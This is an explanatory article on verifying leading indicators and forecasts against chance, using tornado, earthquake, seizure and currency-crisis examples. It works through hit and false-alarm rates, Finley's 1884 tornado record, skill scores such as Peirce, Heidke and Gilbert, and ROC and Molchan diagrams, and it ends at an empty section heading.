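# Scoring leading indicators against chance with hit rates and false alarms

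## What is counted when a leading indicator is scored?

A leading indicator, or precursor, is a measurable signal that its proponents say changes before an event of interest. Candidates include falling exports before a currency crisis, small tremors before a large earthquake and altered brain activity before an epileptic seizure. To score an indicator, an analyst compares its record with the record of events and counts how often the two agree. The practice comes from weather forecasting. In *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, Ebert and Milne (2022) date it to 1884, when a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps published his tornado predictions and other government employees began to argue about how to grade them.

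To call something a leading indicator is to claim that its signal appears more often before events than at other times. A fall in exports before a crisis is no evidence of this if exports fall just as often in calm years. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, claim, in a form others can check, that when an indicator passes a set threshold, a currency crisis may follow within the next 24 months. Because of the word "may", a single false alarm or success can't settle whether the claim is true, so testing it requires a count over many months and many crises.

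### Four choices before the counting starts

An analyst has to fix four things first: the event, the threshold, the warning window and the unit of count.

The definition of the event should be precise enough that two people reading the same record would list the same events. Such a definition is hard to write. Zechar and Zhuang (2010) examined the earthquake-prediction algorithm RTP, whose alarms cover a region and last nine months. Their map of one alarm outlines the region at radii of 100 and 250 kilometres and marks an earthquake that they call "contentious". Where large earthquakes are rare, deciding whether to count one can change the overall score considerably.

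The threshold is the value past which the alarm is on. Without one, an indicator gives no explicit warning. In *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2018) acknowledge that they had not set the threshold needed for an explicit warning in their first illustration, though they later analyse thresholds with a real data set. A low threshold catches more events but also produces more false alarms, and a high one does the reverse. In the working-paper version of their study, Kaminsky and colleagues explain that they chose thresholds to balance the risks of many false signals and many missed crises.

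The warning window is the period after a signal during which an event counts as having been warned of. There is often no agreed value for when the window should end, as *An end-to-end seizure prediction approach using long short-term memory network* acknowledges for epilepsy. The start of the window determines whether an alarm that comes at the last moment, or too late, still earns credit. In *Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy*, each warning lasted at least 90 minutes, and a seizure counted as forecast only if the warning had begun at least five minutes before it, so that merely detecting a seizure did not count as predicting it.

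The minimum lead time required for a hit can greatly change the hit rate, as tornado warnings show. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) found that in 2016 the US National Weather Service issued warnings before 50 per cent of tornadoes touched down, and while another 14 per cent were already on the ground. Until October 2007 the official statistics counted both groups as hits, which would give 2016 a hit rate of 64 per cent. Brooks and Correia point out that under the old rule, a system that detected every tornado only after it had formed would get a perfect score without ever giving advance warning.

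The last choice is the unit of count, which can be a month, an alarm, a region or, where the indicator is a test result, a single AI model. After 2007 the Weather Service divided each tornado into one-minute segments, calculated the share of segments under warning, and averaged those shares over all tornadoes. Pooling a whole year's segments instead gives a result about five percentage points higher for the same warnings and tornadoes, because averaging over tornadoes gives more weight to short-lived ones.

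### The two-by-two table

Consider an invented record of 100 months, where the unit of count is the month. An event occurs in 10 months, the alarm is on in 20, and 6 months have both. That leaves 4 months with an event but no alarm, 14 with an alarm but no event, and 76 with neither. For now, the warning window is the alarm month itself, so an event counts as warned of only if the alarm is on in the same month.

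| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on | 6 hits | 14 false alarms | 20 |
| Alarm off | 4 misses | 76 correct silences | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Five quantities come out of this table. They differ mainly in what stands below the line of the fraction.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | hits ÷ all events | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| False alarm rate (F) | false alarms ÷ all event-free months | 14/90 = 0.16 |
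| False alarm ratio | false alarms ÷ all alarm months | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| Base rate | months with an event ÷ all months | 10/100 = 0.10 |
| Alarm fraction (τ) | months with an alarm ÷ all months | 20/100 = 0.20 |

The false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio both count the 14 false alarms but divide them by different totals. The rate is the share of quiet months in which the alarm came on, which is 16 per cent. Someone who has just seen the alarm come on needs the ratio, because it gives the share of alarm months that passed without an event, which is 70 per cent. Both figures are correct, so a critic can make the indicator look poor by quoting only the ratio, and its inventor can make it look better by quoting only the rate.

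Professionals confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. *False alarms and close calls*, an article about tornado warnings, used "false alarm rate" for the fraction of forecast events that did not occur, which is the ratio, and put it at 0.76 for the United States in 2003. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrects the error and adds a survey of articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals from 2001 to 2007. Of the 26 articles that used the terms, ten used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The correction recommends that each paper state how the figure was calculated. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA, 2019) notes that some calculations of the ratio instead divide by the total number of cases, which would give 14/100, or 0.14, in the example.

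"Hit rate" is also ambiguous. Ebert and Milne list it among the names for the share of all forecasts that were correct, counting silences as forecasts. By that definition, the invented indicator's hit rate is (6 + 76)/100 = 0.82, while the definition in the table gives 0.60. A reader who sees any of these names without a formula should look for the denominator.

### Why a hit rate proves nothing alone

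Six events out of ten sounds respectable. But some of those hits would have come anyway. Suppose somebody switched the alarm on in 20 months drawn from a hat. Each of those months has a 10 per cent chance of containing an event, so the expected number of hits is

$$\frac{\text{alarm months} \times \text{event months}}{\text{all months}} = \frac{20 \times 10}{100} = 2.$$

The chance baseline is the number of hits that alarms unrelated to the events would score on average, which is two for this record. Ebert and Milne credit the idea to Gilbert, one of the sergeant's critics in 1884, and derive the formula by treating alarms and events as independent draws. The indicator has six hits, four more than the baseline. Skill scores turn such an excess into a single number, and significance tests estimate how often luck alone would produce an excess at least as large.

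An alarm left on for all 100 months catches all ten events, for a perfect hit rate of 1.00. Its false alarm rate is also 1.00, and its false alarm ratio is 0.90. The chance baseline is 100 × 10/100 = 10 hits, the same number the alarm caught, so the alarm gives no information about when an event will come. An alarm that never sounds has a false alarm rate of zero but misses every event. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, warns that forecasters can inflate the hit rate by issuing more "yes" forecasts and can improve the false alarm rate by issuing fewer.

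A long warning window can come close to a permanent alarm without looking like one, as the example shows. Suppose the 20 alarm months make up 15 separate alarms, ten lasting one month and five lasting two, and the six hits fall in six different alarms. Nine of the 15 alarms are then false, so the false alarm ratio is 0.60 when counted by alarm, compared with 0.70 when counted by month. Now suppose the analyst extends the window so that an event also counts as warned of if it comes within two months after an alarm ends. Three of the four missed events fall in those extra months, each after a different alarm that had been counted as false.

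The three misses become hits, and the three false alarms become correct alarms. The hit rate rises from 0.60 to 0.90, and the false alarm ratio, counted by alarm, falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The indicator seems to have improved on both measures, although its readings are unchanged.

Each of the 15 alarms now covers two more months, so the number of months under warning rises from 20 to 50 if none of the windows overlap. Unrelated warnings covering 50 months would catch 50 × 10/100 = 5 events. The excess over chance is therefore nine minus five, or four, the same as before, so all the apparent gain came from having half the record under warning. The false alarm rate, counted by month, rises from 14/90 to 41/90, or 0.46.

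According to *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy*, an arbitrary algorithm could approach 100 per cent sensitivity, the medical term for the hit rate, if the window were long enough and seizures frequent enough. *Short-horizon neonatal seizure prediction using EEG-based deep learning* reports that, on a scale of minutes, lengthening the period in which a seizure could count improved the scores and increased the share of time in warning. Tornado warnings, by contrast, became shorter. Their default length dropped from 45 to 30 minutes around 2012, and the share of tornadoes with an advance warning fell from 0.70 in 2011 to 0.50 in 2016. Brooks and Correia attribute the fall mainly to a higher threshold for issuing warnings, as forecasters tried to cut false alarms, and partly to the shorter warnings. Nobody could separate those two causes, or distinguish either from a loss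 of forecasting ability, using the hit rate alone.

As with time, the larger the area a forecast covers, the less informative it is, which Ebert and Milne describe as a "scope challenge". An avalanche warning for a whole mountain region may well come true but still be of little help to a skier choosing a slope.

### Counting the silences

An analyst can count hits, misses and false alarms by listing the events and the alarms and checking which of them match. The fourth cell of the table, correct silences, has no fixed count when time is continuous, because the number depends on how finely the analyst divides the time. For example, the number of times an earthquake did not happen last year depends on whether the analyst counts by day or by hour.

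The invented record illustrates the point when recounted in days. If every month has 30 days, each event takes up one day and the alarm stays on throughout each alarm month, the record now has 3,000 units, of which 600 have an alarm and ten have an event.

| | Counted in months | Counted in days |
|---|---|---|
| Correct silences | 76 | 2,396 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False alarm rate | 0.16 | 0.20 |
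| False alarm ratio | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Base rate | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| Alarm fraction | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hits expected by chance | 2 | 2 |

Dividing time into finer slices leaves the hit rate, the alarm fraction and the chance baseline unchanged. The false alarm ratio and the base rate change, and the false alarm rate approaches the alarm fraction as the slices get finer. A false alarm ratio as high as 0.99 reflects only that an event fills one day while an alarm fills thirty.

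It is difficult to decide which quiet stretches belong in the record, as well as how to slice it. On a blog of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, Greg Stumpf scored tornado warnings minute by minute on a grid and gave two versions of the fourth cell, the correct silences. One counts every grid point with neither warning nor tornado, and the other counts only those where radar shows a storm. In the invented record, the second approach might remove 50 quiet months in which nobody expected an event. That would leave 26 correct silences, more than double the false alarm rate to 14/40 = 0.35, and double the base rate to 0.20, the effect that Brooks (2020) notes for dropping "easy" silences. The number of hits expected by chance would rise from two to four. Adding quiet years to the record would just as easily make the indicator look better.

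Brooks and Correia had to assume a number for the cell that counts correct decisions not to warn. They chose it so that tornadoes made up one tenth of all the situations in which a forecaster considers a warning, a share they call arbitrary. They say this choice affects the size of the results but not their direction. That makes the results more reliable for comparing one year with another than for judging how good the warnings are in absolute terms.

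Many researchers measure time instead of counting cases with no alarm and no event. *Online Prediction of Lead Seizures from iEEG Data* uses the share of the test period spent in warning and the number of false warnings per day. Seismologists pair the alarm fraction with the share of events missed, which is one minus the hit rate. Molchan (2008), in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, treats these two as the standard measures of a prediction method. The length and extent of the record still matter, so for alarms that cover regions, some seismologists weight each area by its past earthquakes, as *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) explains. Quiet areas then add little to the total.

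For a simple enough strategy both measures follow from a formula. *Aperiodicity in one-way Markov cycles and repeat times of large earthquakes* (2011) considers an alarm that comes on *n* time steps after the last earthquake on a fault and stays on until the next one. Write *P(k)* for the probability that *k* steps separate two successive earthquakes, and μ for the average separation. An earthquake that arrives within *n* steps is a miss, and one that arrives later, after *k* steps, has had the alarm on for *k* − *n* of them. Hence

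$$\text{share missed} = \sum_{k \le n} P(k), \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{k > n} (k-n)\,P(k).$$

A longer wait lowers the alarm fraction, τ, and can increase the misses but never reduce them. When *n* = 0 there is no wait, so the alarm is permanent, τ equals one, and nothing is missed.

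## How do skill scores correct for hits that chance would give?

John Finley was the sergeant whose tornado predictions started the argument of 1884. From March to May that year, he stated twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States were favourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. Murphy (1996) pools the results into one table in *The Finley Affair*.

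| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 misses | 2,680 correct silences | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley published the percentage of his forecasts that were correct, which over the three months was (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6 per cent. A forecaster who wrote "no tornado" every time would have been right in 2,752 cases, or 98.2 per cent. But Finley could clearly tell when tornadoes were more likely. One occurred in 28 per cent of the cases where he forecast it, and in less than 1 per cent of the cases where he didn't. The percentage correct doesn't reflect this because the 2,680 correct forecasts of "no tornado" far outnumber the cases in the other three cells.

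Finley could even have raised his percentage by discarding tornado forecasts at random. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, imagines him tossing a coin after each tornado forecast and keeping it only if the coin showed heads. That would have left him with about 14 hits, 37 false alarms, 37 misses and 2,715 correct silences. He would have correctly predicted half as many tornadoes but been right 97.4 per cent of the time.

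### Gilbert, Peirce and Doolittle

In August 1884, a month after Finley's paper came out, a correspondent who signed as "G." complained in *Science* that an "ignoramus in tornado studies" could be right 95 per cent of the time by predicting no tornadoes all season. G. argued that the expert's worth therefore lay in how much better he did than that person. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G. was G. K. Gilbert of the US Geological Survey, though he found nothing in the literature to confirm it.

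Gilbert published a paper under his own name in September. He began with a ratio that leaves out correct "no tornado" forecasts: hits divided by all cases in which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred. That gives 28/(28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. He then pointed out that the ratio is flawed because, at equal skill, it is higher for common events than for rare ones. The same formula gives 0.966 for Finley's "no tornado" forecasts.

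His remedy was to subtract the chance baseline, *e*. Write *a* for hits, *b* for false alarms, *c* for misses, *d* for correct silences and *n* for their total. For Finley's 100 tornado forecasts the baseline is

$$e = \frac{(a+b)(a+c)}{n} = \frac{100 \times 51}{2803} = 1.82.$$

Finley's 28 hits are about 15 times that number, an excess of 26.18. Gilbert took *e* away from both the top and the bottom of his ratio:

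$$\text{Gilbert skill score} = \frac{a-e}{a+b+c-e} = \frac{26.18}{121.18} = 0.216.$$

The corrected formula also gives 0.216 for the "no tornado" forecasts, so the score no longer depends on which outcome the analyst treats as the event. Meteorologists call the uncorrected ratio the threat score or critical success index, and the corrected one the Gilbert skill score or equitable threat score, but Stephenson uses "Gilbert skill score" for the uncorrected 0.228.

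The logician Charles Sanders Peirce replied in November with a note of barely two pages, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He treated a forecaster's record as a mixture of answers from two witnesses. An infallible witness answers a share *i* of the questions, and an ignorant witness answers the rest, saying "tornado" in a share *j* of them regardless of the weather.

A tornado can therefore get a correct warning in two ways. Either the infallible witness took the question, or the ignorant one took it and happened to say "tornado". A false alarm can come only from the ignorant witness. In terms of the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F,

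$$H = i + (1-i)j, \qquad F = (1-i)j.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other removes *j* and leaves Peirce's measure of success, the share of questions that went to the infallible witness:

$$i = H - F = \frac{28}{51} - \frac{72}{2752} = 0.549 - 0.026 = 0.523.$$

Finley's record is thus what we would expect from a forecaster who knew the answer 52.3 per cent of the time and otherwise guessed, saying "tornado" in 5.5 per cent of the guesses. In Peirce's model, the ignorant witness supplies only 1.33 of the 28 hits, fewer than Gilbert's 1.82, because Gilbert's random forecaster issues all 100 warnings at random, while the ignorant witness guesses only in the cases the infallible witness leaves.

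M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, presented a third answer in Washington in December. He argued that success depends both on the share of tornadoes forecast and on the share of tornado forecasts that came true, so he multiplied the two and corrected for chance. The result equals the Peirce score times a mirror-image score, the frequency of tornadoes after a warning minus their frequency without one:

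$$\left(\frac{28}{51} - \frac{72}{2752}\right)\left(\frac{28}{100} - \frac{23}{2703}\right) = 0.523 \times 0.271 = 0.142.$$

A forecaster who was wrong every time would get a perfect 1 on Doolittle's measure, since both factors would be −1. The measure shows how closely forecasts and weather are connected, in either direction, and statisticians now know it as the square of a correlation coefficient.

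### The Heidke score and the odds ratio

In 1888 Doolittle tried correcting Finley's own percentage for chance. Random forecasts with Finley's totals would have been right in 2,655.64 cases, nearly all of them silences. Finley was right in 2,708. Dividing his gain over chance by the largest conceivable gain gives

$$\frac{2708 - 2655.64}{2803 - 2655.64} = \frac{52.36}{147.36} = 0.355.$$

Doolittle had a low opinion of the result, writing in a passage that Murphy quotes that "it is not maintained that it has any scientific value". Peter Heidke published the same formula in 1926, and forecasters have called it the Heidke skill score ever since. Stephenson's article gives the score as 0.365, but the counts give 0.355.

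Medical researchers often use a different measure, the odds ratio, and Stephenson proposed it for weather forecasts. Ahead of a tornado, the odds that Finley forecast one were 28 to 23, or 1.22. When no tornado was coming, the odds that he forecast one anyway were 72 to 2,680, or 0.027. Their ratio is

$$\theta = \frac{ad}{bc} = \frac{28 \times 2680}{72 \times 23} = 45.3.$$

A forecaster without skill has a ratio of one. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research body, misreads Finley's ratio as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm. The true odds were 28 to 72, so most of his tornado forecasts were wrong.

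The attraction of the odds ratio is that its uncertainty is easy to estimate. In large samples its natural logarithm follows a roughly normal distribution, with standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac1a+\frac1b+\frac1c+\frac1d} = \sqrt{\frac1{28}+\frac1{72}+\frac1{23}+\frac1{2680}} = 0.31.$$

The log odds ratio for Finley's forecasts is 3.81, more than 12 standard errors above the zero expected from a forecaster without skill. A 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from about 25 to 82. The 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado add almost nothing to the uncertainty, which comes almost entirely from the smallest cells.

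The Peirce score has a standard error of about 0.07, which puts it between roughly 0.39 and 0.66. Three months of forecasts show beyond reasonable doubt that Finley had some skill, but they give only a rough estimate of how much. These margins are probably too narrow, because both formulas treat the 2,803 cases as independent, whereas one storm system can bring tornadoes to several neighbouring districts on the same day.

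The odds ratio breaks down when a cell is empty. A forecaster with no false alarms gets an infinite ratio however many events he misses, which led Frank Woodcock to reject the measure in 1976. Stephenson replies that the standard error also becomes infinite, so nobody who calculates it will mistake the ratio for proof of perfection. He asks for exact tests when any cell falls below five. This is a serious restriction for rare events, where there may be only two or three hits.

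### Why the same table gives 0.22, 0.36 and 0.52

Gilbert's, Heidke's and Peirce's scores look unrelated as usually written, but each can be put as Finley's 26.18 extra hits divided by something.

| Score | What divides the 26.18 extra hits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peirce | extra hits of a perfect forecaster: 51 − 0.93 = 50.07 | 0.52 |
| Heidke | the extra hits plus half the errors: 26.18 + 47.5 = 73.68 | 0.36 |
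| Gilbert | the extra hits plus all the errors: 26.18 + 95 = 121.18 | 0.22 |

(The 0.93 is the number of hits expected if a perfect forecaster's 51 warnings fell at random.) All three scores are zero when hits equal the chance baseline and one when there are no errors, so a forecaster who beats chance on one beats it on all three. Between those two points, the scores differ in how heavily they penalize errors, of which Finley made 95.

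The Peirce score measures how much more often Finley forecast a tornado when one occurred than when none did. The Heidke score gives the share of a random forecaster's errors that he avoided. Chance would have produced 147.36 errors, and he made 95. Gilbert's score covers only the cases in which a tornado was forecast or occurred, and gives the share he got right after removing the hits expected by chance. The odds ratio has no upper limit, so its value of 45 can't be compared directly with the other scores. It measures association, and Stephenson warns against reading a high value as a large amount of skill.

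The coin-tossing forecaster shows that the chance correction works. His percentage correct is higher than Finley's, but his Peirce score is 0.26 against Finley's 0.52, his Gilbert score is 0.15 against 0.22, and his odds ratio is 28 against 45.

However, no skill score can correct for a table that counts hits, misses and false alarms badly. In *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), Hazen objected that a tornado five miles outside the district Finley had named would count against him twice, as a false alarm in one district and a miss in the next. For the forecasts of June 1885, Gilbert's uncorrected ratio was 8/53, or 15 per cent. Hazen gave partial credit for storms that came close and got 49 per cent. He didn't work out what randomly placed warnings would have scored under the same generous rules, so his figure is weak evidence of skill.

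Hazen made a better point about the correct forecasts of no tornado. He argued that tornadoes were likely on perhaps 50 special days a year, and that the fair comparison was with guesses made on those days. If a tornado was plausible in only 500 of Finley's 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, removing the rest lowers the Peirce score from 0.52 to 0.42, the Heidke score from 0.36 to 0.29 and the Gilbert score from 0.22 to 0.17. The odds ratio falls from 45 to 8, because it is directly proportional to the number of these forecasts. Finley still has skill on every measure, but much of the original odds ratio came from cases in which he could hardly have been wrong.

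### Moving the threshold: the ROC curve

Finley's forecasts were simply yes or no. When an indicator is a number, its table depends on the threshold for counting it as a yes, and a badly placed threshold can make a good indicator look poor. The usual remedy is to plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold. This gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from the theory of detecting signals in noise.

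The invented record used earlier has 100 months and ten events. With its threshold set at the middle of three possible levels, the alarm was on in 20 months and caught six events.

| Threshold | Alarm months | Hits | False alarms | H | F | Peirce score | Heidke score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Middle | 20 | 6 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
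| Low | 40 | 8 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The curve starts at the bottom left corner, where the alarm is never on and both rates are zero. It rises through the three points to the top right corner, where the alarm is always on and both rates are one. The diagonal between those corners represents chance, because alarms unrelated to the events would cover the same share of event months as of quiet months, so H would equal F. The height of any point above the diagonal is H − F, the Peirce score at that threshold.

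The area under the curve combines the results for all thresholds into one number. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.78 here, compared with 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for a perfect indicator. The area is the probability that the indicator was higher in a randomly chosen event month than in a randomly chosen quiet month, with ties counting as half. The invented record has 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of event and quiet months, and the indicator ranks the equivalent of 702 of them correctly.

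Calculating the area doesn't require choosing a threshold, so nobody can inflate the score by picking a lucky one. But the area includes thresholds that no one would use. In the example, 0.58 of the 0.78 lies to the right of the lowest threshold, where the alarm would be on for more than 40 months in every 100. Two indicators can have equal areas even if only one catches many events with few false alarms, so an analyst should look at the curve itself, especially its left-hand end if events are rare.

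Stephenson noticed that if the odds ratio stays fixed while the threshold moves, the points trace the curve

$$H = \frac{\theta F}{1 + (\theta - 1)F},$$

and that curves of this shape closely resemble those found in weather forecasting. To the extent that the resemblance holds, the odds ratio describes an indicator whatever its threshold, which the Peirce and Heidke scores do not. It holds only roughly in the invented record, where the ratio falls from 12 at the high threshold to 7 at the low one.

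Redefining the event has a different effect from moving the alarm threshold. In slides on Met Office forecasts, Stephenson shows the hit rate, false alarm rate and Peirce score all shrinking towards zero as the event becomes rarer. A Peirce score of 0.3 for a very rare event may therefore be harder to achieve than 0.5 for a common one. Seismologists use the Molchan diagram, which is closely related to the ROC curve but uses the alarm fraction in place of the false alarm rate.

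### The case for using only the Peirce score

Analysts can make their results look better by trying several scores and reporting the most favorable one. To prevent this for rare and severe events, Ebert and Milne set three requirements for a measure of skill. They argue that, among the scores in the forecasting literature, only Peirce's meets all three.

One requirement for a skill score is that it correct for chance. Neither the percentage correct nor Gilbert's original score of 0.228 does so. An uncorrected score can still be higher for better forecasts, but the value it gives a forecaster with no skill changes from table to table, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the forecaster did better than chance.

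A forecaster's score should also take the tornadoes that occurred as given and measure how well he anticipated them. This requirement rests on what philosophers call direction of fit, which Ebert and Milne illustrate with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say butter but the man bought margarine, the man's mistake is in his shopping, while the detective's is in his list. A forecaster is like the detective because his job is to match the weather.

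The Peirce score does this, because its two fractions divide by the numbers of events and non-events. The mirror-image score inside Doolittle's formula divides by the numbers of forecasts, which amounts to judging the weather by the forecasts. Ebert and Milne similarly criticize F1, a standard measure in information retrieval, because it mixes the share of events caught with the share of alarms that came true.

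They object to the Heidke score because its denominator compares Finley with a forecaster who was right all 2,803 times. Finley issued 100 tornado forecasts when there were 51 tornadoes, so he had to be wrong at least 49 times. A perfect forecaster would have issued only 51, and a random forecaster who issued 51 would have been right by luck more often than one who issued 100. The Heidke formula therefore bases its perfect score on 51 tornado forecasts but its deduction for luck on 100.

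If the deduction for luck matches the ideal, the denominator falls from 147.36 to 100.14. The result is 52.36/100.14, or 0.523, which is the Peirce score. Criminologists correct the mismatch the other way, by comparing a forecaster only with others who issue the same number of warnings. Ebert and Milne argue that "forecasting is a scientific activity, not a handicap sport" and reject this comparison as too lenient.

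The remaining requirement is that a miss should count for more than a false alarm when the event is severe. In an invented example, two forecasters each have 5 hits, 500 correct silences and six errors. Forecaster A has one miss and five false alarms, and B has five misses and one false alarm. The Peirce score is 0.823 for A and 0.498 for B, while the Heidke score is 0.619 for both.

This example is weaker than it looks because A's record contains six events and B's contains ten. If both forecasters had a record with ten events and 501 non-events, and each made the same number of errors as before, A would have nine hits. A would then also have the higher Heidke score, 0.74 to B's 0.62.

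Ebert and Milne prove that, when events are rare and the weather is held fixed, an extra miss lowers the Heidke score more than an extra false alarm does. They grant that the score gives forecasters the right incentive in that respect. The argument from weighting errors therefore shows that the two scores differ in degree. The argument about the ideal forecaster distinguishes them more strongly.

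The choice of score can affect how often a service warns of avalanches. One forecasting method looks up the past days most similar to today and forecasts an avalanche if at least *k* of them had one. Using results that Heierli and colleagues published in 2004, Ebert and Milne find that the Peirce score is highest at *k* = 2 for Swiss data and *k* = 3 for Scottish data. The Heidke score is highest at *k* = 3 and *k* = 5 respectively, so a service that used it would warn less often. For the Swiss data, never forecasting an avalanche would give the highest percentage correct.

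### Does the Peirce score encourage too many alarms?

On Finley's table, one more hit raises the Peirce score by 1/51, while one more false alarm lowers it by 1/2,752. A forecaster can therefore accept almost 54 false alarms for each additional hit without lowering his score. He can raise it by warning in any group of cases where tornadoes are even slightly more common than the overall 1.8 per cent. In the invented record, lowering the threshold from middle to low added 20 alarm months containing two events. The Peirce score did not change, because that rate exactly matches the base rate of 10 per cent.

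Suppose Finley had issued another 500 tornado forecasts and ten of them had come true, when chance alone would have given about nine.

| | Finley's record | With 500 more warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 28 | 38 |
| False alarms | 72 | 562 |
| False alarm ratio | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Peirce score | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Heidke score | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Gilbert score | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The new warnings are barely better than random, yet the Peirce score rises while the other two scores fall sharply. False alarms hardly affect the Peirce score when correct silences are very numerous, which Stephenson calls a weakness. CAWCR likewise notes that for rare events the score approaches the hit rate, which anyone can raise by warning more often.

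Ebert and Milne accept that their preferred score encourages more warnings than Heidke's does. They think this follows from penalising misses heavily and consider it "a feature and not a defect". They treat how much overwarning is too much as a separate question, which depends on the kind of event and on whether people keep trusting the forecasters. They also limit their claim to the quality of forecasts, meaning how well forecasts match what happened, and do not address their value to users.

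The reply is reasonable for tornadoes and avalanches, where a miss can kill. But the figure of 54 to one is the ratio of quiet cases to tornado cases in Finley's record, and it doesn't depend on how deadly a miss is. If the record were restricted to plausible tornado days, as Hazen wanted, and 500 correct silences were left, the figure would fall to 11 to one, though a missed tornado would be just as deadly. An equally rare but harmless event would also get 54 to one. For severe events that are common, the weighting reverses and the score penalizes false alarms more than misses, which Ebert and Milne concede would be a liability.

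## What counts as chance when alarms last and events cluster?

Finley's forecasts covered fixed districts and hours, so he could count the quiet cases. Earthquake alarms have no natural length, as Kagan (2007) notes in *On earthquake predictability measurement*, so seismologists measure chance success by the alarm fraction, τ.

### The binomial test

If an earthquake is equally likely to come at any moment, it has a probability τ of falling inside an alarm by luck. When *N* earthquakes come independently of each other and of the alarms, the number of lucky hits follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin. The probability of at least *h* lucky hits is

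$$p = \sum_{n=h}^{N} \binom{N}{n}\,\tau^{n}(1-\tau)^{N-n}.$$

Suppose alarms cover a fifth of a record and catch five of its ten earthquakes. Luck would give two hits on average, and the formula gives p = 0.033 for five or more. This is below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting luck as an explanation, so the indicator passes. With four hits, p would be 0.12 and the indicator would fail.

Now suppose the five hits were a large earthquake and four aftershocks, all in the same week and inside the same alarm. An alarm that happened to be on that week would catch all five, so they are closer to one success than to five. The record then has six independent events, the cluster and five isolated earthquakes, and the indicator caught one of them. The probability of doing at least that well by luck is

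$$p = 1 - 0.8^{6} = 0.74.$$

The alarms and the earthquakes are the same in both calculations. Only the assumption about which earthquakes are independent has changed.

Time under two overlapping alarms should count only once in the alarm fraction. *VAN earthquake predictions* (Kagan, 1996) describes 29 Greek predictions, each lasting 22 days, in a record of 1,065 days. Their lengths add up to 60 per cent of the record, but they cover only 42 per cent of it.

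Zechar and Jordan used the binomial formula to calculate the boundary a set of alarms must cross to count as significant. *A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data* (2019) works out this boundary for ten earthquakes. At the 5 per cent level, a single hit is significant only if alarms cover less than about 0.5 per cent of the time, and five hits are significant if they cover up to 22 per cent. Even ten hits out of ten are not significant if alarms cover more than 74 per cent.

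A real record can stay close to this boundary for decades. *Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis* (Molchan and Romashkova, 2010) examined M8, an algorithm that issues alarms for the world's largest earthquakes. From 1992 to 2009, its alarms had a τ of 0.325 and caught 10 of 18 earthquakes of magnitude 8.0 to 8.5 (p = 0.037). With a cautious upper estimate of τ, 0.354, p rises to 0.064. At that higher τ, one more earthquake would have moved p to 0.094 if M8 had missed it, or to 0.038 if M8 had caught it.

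### The Molchan diagram

The binomial test evaluates one set of alarms. The Molchan diagram covers every threshold, as the ROC curve does, but it plots the share of earthquakes missed against τ, so the chance line runs from the top left, where the alarm is never on, to the bottom right, where it is always on. Alarms that do better than chance fall below this line.

A point well above the line also carries information, because swapping the alarm's on and off periods moves the point to the matching position below the line.

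The vertical distance from the line down to a point is H − τ, the hit rate minus the alarm fraction. When events are brief, this distance is close to the Peirce score. The invented record of 100 months, with H = 0.6 and τ = 0.2, has a distance of 0.40 and a Peirce score of 0.44.

Some researchers prefer the ratio H/τ, called the probability gain, which is 3 in the same record. *ANADEF* (2026), which tests a new earthquake alarm, warns that this ratio can become extremely large when τ is tiny and the sample is small. If alarms cover 0.1 per cent of the time and catch one of ten earthquakes, the gain is 100, but it would be zero if they had missed that one.

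Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, summarise the diagram by the area above the indicator's curve. This area skill score is 1 for a perfect indicator, 0 for one that is as wrong as possible, and 0.5 on average for a random one. Joining the points for the invented record's three thresholds with straight lines gives a score of 0.75.

When an indicator varies continuously, lowering the threshold raises τ from zero to one, and each earthquake becomes a hit at some value of τ. The score is one minus the average of those values. For an indicator without skill, each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one, so the score has a mean of 1/2 and, if the earthquakes are independent, a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12N}$. With ten earthquakes, the standard deviation is 0.09, and an indicator without skill would score above 0.65 about one time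 in 20. Zechar and Jordan (2010) derive the exact distribution, which is approximately normal, in *The Area Skill Score Statistic for Evaluating Earthquake Predictability Experiments*.

### Weighting by where earthquakes usually happen

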